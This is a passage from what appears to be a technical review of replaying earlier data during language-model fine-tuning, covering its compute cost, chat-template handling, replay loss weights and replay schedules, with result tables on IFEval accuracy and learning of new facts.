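| 25% | 1.33 | 5,333 | 3,000 | 405 |
| 60% | 2.50 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 1,824 |

The number of training steps rises faster than the replay fraction. Going from no replay to 10% adds 444 steps, whereas going from 50% to 60% adds 2,000. Kotha and Liang consider the extra steps generally acceptable because fine-tuning is rarely limited by computation. Their argument is most persuasive for small target sets, but the largest replay fraction in the table comes from work on mid-training, where runs are often much longer.

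Even a large share of replay can add little to total training compute for a developer who also pretrains the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for Olmo 3 7B and 45 billion tokens for all post-training of the Olmo 3 family. If replay made up 60% of the tokens in all of that post-training, it would add 67.5 billion tokens, or about 1.1% of the pretraining total. But with the same share of replay, someone who only tunes a downloaded model would need two and a half times as much compute for the tuning run.

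The step formula is exact only if every step uses the same amount of compute. That is roughly true when examples are packed into windows of equal length, but Shi and colleagues trained on separate sequences of very different lengths. Half of their sequences were replay, so the formula gives twice the compute of training without replay. Measured in response tokens, however, their replay data was roughly 8 to 17 times as large as the new data, which would suggest a much larger increase.

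The measured increase in compute was closer to the increase in the number of sequences. On the biomedical facts, InstructReplay took 1.6 to 2.2 GPU-hours per model. The closest available comparison, ordinary training on answers rewritten by the original model, took 0.7 to 1.0, so InstructReplay used about 2.1 to 2.9 times as many GPU-hours. The GPUs processed one sequence at a time, and short sequences probably left much of their capacity unused.

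InstructReplay's soft targets account for some of the extra time because, unlike hard targets, they require the frozen original model to process each replayed answer too. Computing predictions alone takes roughly a third of the compute of a full training step. With equal numbers of equally long replay and target sequences, this would raise the total compute from 2 to about 2.3 times that of training without replay.

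Self-generated replay also takes compute to generate. Shi and colleagues needed 1.6 to 2.0 GPU-hours per model to generate 4.9 million tokens of start-token text, slightly more than a tuning run that used it. They could reuse the text for both subjects, and each reuse lowers the generation time per run.

### Ways to limit the costs

A developer can leave the chat template off raw text so that the model can learn to treat documents and conversations differently. Wrapping a web page in the template as if it were an answer would teach the model to respond to users with web pages. The start-token results show that a model can train on text without a template and still produce good layout, but they don't compare the same text with and without the template. Leaving it off may not be enough when the text resembles a conversation, since the dialogue in the OPT-IML experiment had no instruction wrapper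 either.

The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using the template's separator token already during pretraining, on data that included questions and answers, and credits this with a seamless transition to chat tuning. This puts the token in text that already has the matching structure, while ordinary documents can go without it.

Packing raw text and instructions into the same window could also let an unrelated document influence the answer that follows it. Iyer and colleagues prevented this by letting each token attend only to earlier tokens from its own example. They report that this improved stability and performance, but they didn't test its effect on raw-text replay separately.

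Reweighting the loss limits how strongly replay influences the model's parameters, but it doesn't save computation because the model still has to process the replayed text. Shi and colleagues tried several loss weights on the engineering facts, and every run with replay used the same number of replayed sequences.

| Weight of the replay loss | IFEval, SmolLM3 | IFEval, Qwen3 | New facts learned, SmolLM3 | New facts learned, Qwen3 |
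|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.8% | 80.8% | – | – |
| 0 | 20.0% | 37.5% | 7.6 points | 8.8 points |
| 0.25 | 67.5% | 74.2% | 5.7 points | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 63.3% | 70.0% | 6.3 points | 8.8 points |
| 4 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 4.7 points | 7.4 points |

A replay weight of 0.25 recovered most of the lost instruction following, and raising it to 4 brought no clear benefit. At the highest weight, Qwen3 learned about a quarter less than at 0.25. The IFEval test had only 120 prompts, so a four-point difference is about five prompts. These results come from replaying the models' own answers. Replaying web pages at a higher weight might harm the format instead of preserving it.

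Lowering the replay fraction late in training would give the instruction format more influence over the final weights. Kotha and Liang's mid-training results offer some indirect support, since loss falls especially fast as the learning rate drops at the end, so target data is valuable then. But forgetting accumulates during training, so Thede and colleagues' adaptive method raises the replay share over time. A schedule that improves format adherence may therefore be worse for retention. Neither result shows how a falling replay share affects format adherence.

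A developer could also end training with a short phase of instruction data only. Order mattered in the Qwen3-32B experiments. When the researchers added replay after the trait training instead of mixing it in from the start, GPQA accuracy recovered to 71.2%, but the trait eroded. The score on a test measure labelled "murder", where lower is better, was 0.48, compared with 0.054 for the mixed recipe. The two runs started from different checkpoints, so the size of the difference is unreliable, but the result is still a reason not to finish on replay alone.

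Forgetting can return during a final phase without replay. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, 300 steps on short factual answers cut IFEval accuracy by 45 points. A brief phase on varied instructions would probably do less harm, because it would exercise many of the abilities at risk. A developer can test format adherence and general ability just before and after the phase, and keep the earlier checkpoint if the loss outweighs the gain.
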